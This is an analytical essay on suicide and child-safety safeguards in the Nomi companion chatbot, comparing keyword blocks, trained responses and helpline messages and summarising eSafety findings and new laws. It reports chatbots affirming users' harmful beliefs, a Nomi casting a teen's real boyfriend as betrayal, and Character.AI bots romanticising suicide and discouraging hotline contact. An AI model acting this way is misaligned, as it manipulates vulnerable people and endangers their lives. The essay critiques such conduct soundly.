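A keyword block fails the novelist because it reacts to a word regardless of the fiction around it, so she either gives up or learns to write in euphemisms. A well-trained model could help her write the characters' grief and fear while leaving out anything that would work as instructions. If it couldn't tell whether the scene was fiction, it could ask. A helpline message would briefly irritate her. Nowatzki asked for one under every reply, which could become tiresome, but the company could show it once per conversation.

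The keyword block can fail the distressed woman in two ways. If she never uses a listed word, it does nothing. Jain made this point to Guo about Character.AI's defence that nobody had mentioned suicide in a boy's final chat, saying that people "don't actually have to invoke the word" to be understood. If the woman does use a listed word, the block shuts her out just as she has found the courage to say it, and Cardinell is right to fear that rejection.

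A chatbot could be trained to respond much better by asking how long she has felt this way, taking the answer seriously and encouraging her to tell someone close to her. Cardinell argued on Hard Fork that a friend should sometimes offer a hug and say that it will be all right, as he had done for a partner in a past relationship. Newton objected that Cardinell, as a human being, could notice and step in if someone was starting to make a plan. Part of Cardinell's answer is that a Nomi that remembers earlier conversations might be able to tell work stress from something worse.

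A helpline message would let her keep talking and also point her towards a person, but it would appear only if the software recognised what she meant. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that gaps in ChatGPT's protections usually arise because a classifier underestimates the severity of the content. Still, if the software misses her meaning, she is no worse off than she would have been without it.

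A keyword block may help the man in the role-play. He has said plainly what he means to do, and stopping a story that has become part of his plan is better than continuing it. But the block would not trigger if he wrote only that he wanted to join a dead character, as Nowatzki did at first.

This case is the hardest for the trained response. After weeks of role-play, the model is likely to treat his words as the next line of the story, but it has to detect that the story is over. Steering him to a safer topic in character, as The Banner says Nomis do, may not be enough, because he could take a character's concern as more fiction. A helpline message comes from outside the story, but it is inadequate on its own, because a phone number can't make up for a reply above it that tells him to go ahead.

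A company can refuse a dangerous request and still let the person keep talking. OpenAI, for example, says it trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, move towards a safer response and show local crisis resources.

The representative's objection is an argument against keyword blocks and cutting people off, so it is a reasonable reply to the "hard stop" in Nowatzki's support ticket. It is also worth weighing in California, where legislators have considered something close to a hard stop in a bill on "crisis interruption pauses" for companion chatbots. But the 988 message that Nowatzki requested as a minimum doesn't reject users or block words, so the harm done by refusals is no argument against it. Cardinell had accepted this kind of message in principle on Hard Fork, nine months before the company's email to Guo, saying that it did not have to be "all or nothing".

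### Training and sycophancy

The company's preference for training has some merit, since only a trained response, of the three guardrails, can both help the novelist with her scene and comfort the distressed woman. Nomi's design may also suit this approach. Cardinell told TechCrunch that before the model replies, it goes through an "explicit introspection step" in which it picks out the memories relevant to the user's message. A model that does this well can use far more context than a filter that relies on a list of words.

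Training doesn't necessarily keep the company's opinions out of users' private conversations. The representative said the company teaches its model "a core prosocial motivation", and somebody at Glimpse AI has to decide what counts as prosocial. That is a moral opinion, and users can't inspect it as easily as they can see a helpline message on the screen. It is fine for a company to teach its chatbot to value a user's life, but once it has done so, it can't object to other guardrails on the ground that they impose values.

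The more serious problem is reliability, and the best evidence for it comes from Cardinell. In May 2026 he called sycophancy the hardest problem in companion AI, and he also told Axios that models have no "internal concept of truth" and affirm whatever a user tells them. That may be too strong, because models differ widely in how often they go along with a simulated user in crisis, which suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce sycophancy. Still, he was describing a tendency his own company is struggling with, and this badly undermines a policy of trusting the model.

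Suicidal people often believe things that a good friend would dispute, such as that their family would be better off without them. To help, a chatbot has to disagree with someone it was built to please. A chatbot that tends to affirm whatever it hears will do worst with the users who most need disagreement. Teaching it to listen and care won't necessarily fix this, because agreeing can look like caring. Memory could make matters worse if the model keeps retrieving a user's hopeless remarks and treating them as facts about their life. *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of the bill on interruption pauses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, similarly describes sycophantic companions drawing vulnerable people into a feedback loop that reinforces harmful beliefs.

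A classifier outside the model also makes mistakes, but it doesn't have to keep a conversation going or please a user. Suppose a trained model mishandles one suicidal conversation in 20 and a separate classifier misses one in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would fail in only one such conversation in 200. The real gain would be smaller, since both can miss a vague euphemism. It would be greatest when a user states a plan in plain words and the model agrees with it as part of the story.

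## What safeguards did Nomi have, and what have regulators required?

The fullest public account of Nomi's guardrails comes from Glimpse AI's answers to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to the company and to the makers of three other companion services, Character.AI, Chai and Chub AI. It warned that companies that failed to answer could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. In March 2026, eSafety published a summary of the answers. They cover July to September 2025, after Nowatzki's and Ciriello's tests and around the time of the update that Cardinell announced in August.

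### From training to reply

According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, about 17% of Nomi's models were its own, 67% were unmodified commercial models, and 17% were models fine-tuned by an open-source community. eSafety did not publish the number of models, but every percentage it gave for Nomi is close to a multiple of one sixth, so Nomi probably used six models, one of them its own. Twelve would also fit, though that seems like a lot for a company of seven people. Nomi's own model matters most here because it presumably writes the companions' replies.

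The company said it did no initial training of this model, which confirms that it fine-tuned an existing one. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer, based on their ratings or comparisons. During this training, a classifier checked for self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The company also fine-tuned its models on users' past conversations. Character.AI and Chai did the same, but the practice is hard to reconcile with Cardinell's comparison of a private chat to a bedroom.

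The next chance to catch a problem is when a user sends a message. The company used classifiers and keyword lists on some models, but half the models had no check for self-harm or pornography, and a third had none for child sexual abuse material. The company's own model had no self-harm check, so if it generates the replies, a user could type out a plan for suicide and no separate software would check the message before the chatbot answered.

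eSafety's report contradicts itself on how many of Nomi's models had checks on their replies. In the text, 17% of the models lacked a check for self-harm and 33% lacked one for pornography. In the description of the accompanying chart, those figures are 83% and 67%. Somebody probably mixed up the share of models with checks and the share without. I lean towards the chart's figures.

According to both versions, the company checks replies for child sexual abuse material on only half its models, so it would be odd for it to check nearly all of them for self-harm. The only reply filter the company described in any detail was a keyword list for child sexual abuse material. The text also lists the company's main model among those without a pornography check, in a sentence that could be read as covering self-harm too.

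Testing was a stronger safeguard. The company red-teamed only some of its models, but it said that thousands of beta testers had tested its own model for self-harm and child sexual abuse material, and that it held back models that failed the self-harm checks. Since its own model had no filter on users' messages, the company relied heavily on those tests.

However, when eSafety asked for each tool's error rate, Glimpse AI said it did not know the rates for some tools and no longer recorded them for others, though it had had them more than a year earlier. Character.AI gave no error rates either, but said it measured how much harmful material its classifiers caught and how often they were right. Without such measurements, Glimpse AI had no good way of knowing whether its August update had made suicidal conversations safer.

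### No crisis referral

When the software did detect self-harm in a user's message, Nomi did not direct the user to a helpline or other support. Nowatzki had asked at the beginning of the year for a message referring users to support, and the company still had not added one by the end of September. According to the University of Technology Sydney's account of the report, none of the four services referred users to support, but Character.AI told eSafety that it did.

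The company was responding to a question about sentiment analysis, software that judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. It said that a language model learns to detect a user's feelings during training, and that a properly trained model is better at responding "intuitively and empathetically" to distress. This is a respectable reason not to use sentiment analysis. None of the other three services used it either, and Chai called it "technically inappropriate" for fiction, where a gloomy passage may not reflect the writer's own feelings.

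But the explanation doesn't account for the missing referral. If the model can tell that a user is in distress, the company could have it trigger a helpline message without a keyword list or a second classifier, and this becomes easier as the model gets better at detecting distress.

None of the seven employees had a dedicated safety job, although the company said that staff spent time on safety. Few people in a business that small can have only one job, so the lack of dedicated safety staff is less damning than it would be at a large company. But it is unclear who would notice a pattern of dangerous replies. Over the three months, the company confirmed only two user reports about self-harm as breaches of its terms. This is poor evidence of safety, because the terms did not specifically prohibit instruction in suicide or self-harm, and only the user is there to complain about a private chat.

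### "Uncensored" with exceptions

Nomi never applied "uncensored" literally. It blocked keywords and descriptions to stop users creating characters that presented as minors. It did not let users share their characters or upload photographs to copy a likeness. On some image and video models, it used keyword lists to catch prompts for self-harm, pornography and child sexual abuse material. It then told the user to stop and kept the details for future red-teaming.

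The representative who wrote to Guo had objected to "simple word blocks", yet the company used them for images. It could reasonably treat images and text differently, because an image prompt is usually short and a filter loses little by ignoring what came before it, whereas the meaning of a word about suicide in a long conversation depends heavily on context. That would justify a better filter for text, but the company's own model had no self-harm filter on users' messages.

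The block on characters presented as minors should have caught the persona in Ciriello's test. eSafety gives no date for the block, so the company may have added it after the test, or Ciriello may have got around it.

Enforcement was also weak. A user who repeatedly prompted for child sexual abuse material received a seven-day suspension, which eSafety considered inappropriate for unlawful material. The company did not warn such users that they might be committing a crime. It also did not tell eSafety that it reported the material to the authorities or to the American clearing house for such reports, as American companies must when they find it.

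After September 2025, the company added a hidden instruction to every Nomi's "Boundaries" section, telling it to reject child sexual abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. Users normally write in that section themselves, but this instruction is always present. The change is sensible and should help with a chatbot on default settings, like Nowatzki's Crystal. In a long role-play, though, a sycophantic model may follow what the user has written instead of the instruction.

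### The comparison with Character.AI

Character.AI reported safeguards at every stage where Nomi's were missing or partial.

| Safeguard, July to September 2025 | Nomi | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm check on users' messages | Missing on half its models, including its own | On all models |
| Self-harm check on replies | Missing on 17% or 83% of models, depending on which part of the report is right | On all relevant models |
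| Crisis referral | None | When a message matched a list of terms |
| Red-teaming | Some models | All models in use |
| Dedicated safety staff | 0 of 7 employees | 37, including 11 contracted moderators |
| Confirmed user reports about self-harm | 2 | 642 |

The difference in staff mostly reflects size. Character.AI claimed 20 million monthly users in 2025, or about 540,000 for each of its 37 safety workers. eSafety considered that number of workers limited.

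Character.AI had more safeguards, but in late 2024 Harrison Dupré found that it still hosted many chatbots devoted to suicide, one of which discouraged reporters from contacting a suicide hotline.

Many of these chatbots advertised skill in suicide prevention in their profiles, but drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits brought by families and filed for bankruptcy that October.

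All of this comes from what the companies told eSafety, which ran no technical tests and did not judge how well any tool worked. There is a contradiction over Chai as well as over Nomi's replies. eSafety lists Chai among the services that did not direct users to support, then quotes Chai as saying that a substitute model gave "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". The gaps that Glimpse AI admitted are probably real, since it had no reason to invent them. Its claims about beta testing and withheld models deserve more caution.

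### Minors and age checks

eSafety's main concern was children. In its survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 0.3% had ever used Nomi. That is about six children, so the national figure it implies, around 7,500, is very rough.

Testers from Common Sense Media and Stanford examined what a teenager might find on Nomi, Character.AI and Replika, and published their results in April 2025. One tester asked a Nomi whether having a real boyfriend made the user unfaithful to it. The chatbot replied that being with someone else "would be a betrayal of that promise", according to Duffy in *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn't use AI companion apps, safety group says*. A reply like this could harm a lonely teenager even if it contains no words that a filter would block.

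Common Sense Media rated companion chatbots as a group "Unacceptable" for minors, and it published most of its findings for the group rather than for each service. Several of the most alarming examples in news coverage came from the other two services, including a Character.AI chatbot that encouraged a tester who showed signs of mania to go camping alone. There is therefore less public evidence about Nomi in particular than the shared rating suggests. Still, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Pluribus News that the testers had found it "all too easy" to get around whatever guardrails existed, which casts doubt on the idea that only determined attackers see such replies.

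In a statement to Harrison Dupré for *Stanford Researchers Say No Kid Under 18 Should Be Using AI Chatbot Companions*, Cardinell agreed that children should not use "Nomi or any other conversational AI app". His position is broader than Common Sense Media's recommendation, which concerned companions. He supported stronger age checks "so long as those mechanisms fully maintain user privacy and anonymity". He also supplied a screenshot in which a Nomi urged a user with signs of psychosis to see a doctor. One example chosen by the company shows that the model can respond well, but not how often it does. The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots—under force of law, assessment says* noted that Nomi's representatives had not responded to the test results.

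Nomi's practice fell well short of Cardinell's position. The testers found that a false birthdate was enough to get past its honor-system age check. In 2025, The Conversation reported that Google Play rated the app for ages 12 and over. Nomi's terms still restricted it to adults, so the rating gave parents the wrong idea of what the app was for.

His condition about anonymity deserves to be taken seriously. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, argued in a letter quoted by The Markup that age verification "threatens the free speech and privacy of all users". People tell companion chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a leaked list of their names could ruin lives. Chai Research's *Urgent Help and Support Services* describes checks in which an outside company handles a selfie or a government-issued identity document. Cardinell's condition, read strictly,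 would exclude both methods.

An app store that already knows a customer's age could confirm to Nomi that the person is an adult without sharing their name. In February 2026, Apple announced tighter checks for adult apps in Australia, but these would not cover people who use Nomi in a browser. eSafety says Glimpse AI has since committed to "implementing further age assurance functionality", but did not specify the method.

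### What the rules now require

American state officials began with warning letters. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to Nomi and 11 other recipients about sexualised conversations with children, as the Illinois Attorney General (2025) announced. A second letter, sent in December to 13 recipients including Nomi, came from 42 attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

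In the December letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2025), the officials asked companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to 16 safeguards, including safety tests before release, a permanent warning on the chat screen, and named executives responsible for harmful output. They also wanted companies to separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue, which would be difficult for Nomi with its seven employees. The officials singled out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Nomi uses, because it can teach a model to match users' beliefs rather than the truth. The letter was not a law, but the officials warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking existing laws.

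Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes are binding, and most took effect on 9 March 2026. Companion services must either prevent their chatbots from generating sexually explicit and other unsuitable material for children or use appropriate age assurance. They must also provide "appropriate crisis and mental health information and services", in eSafety's words. It is unclear from eSafety's summary whether this information has to appear in the chat when a user mentions suicide. A company that disobeys a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

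California and New York have more specific requirements. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a service to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including a crisis referral when a user expresses such thoughts, and to publish its details. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), written to comply with the California law, is one example. When its chatbot, Pi, detects such content, it acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to seek support and directs them to local crisis resources.

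SB 243 also lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). The cases in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's survey of court records up to late October 2026, concern Character.AI and OpenAI, not Glimpse AI. Moen found that no court had yet held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

Both state laws would require the crisis referral that Nomi lacked in 2025. The changes Glimpse AI later reported to eSafety included better detection of self-harm material and the hidden instruction, but no crisis referral, so they would not satisfy either law on their own.
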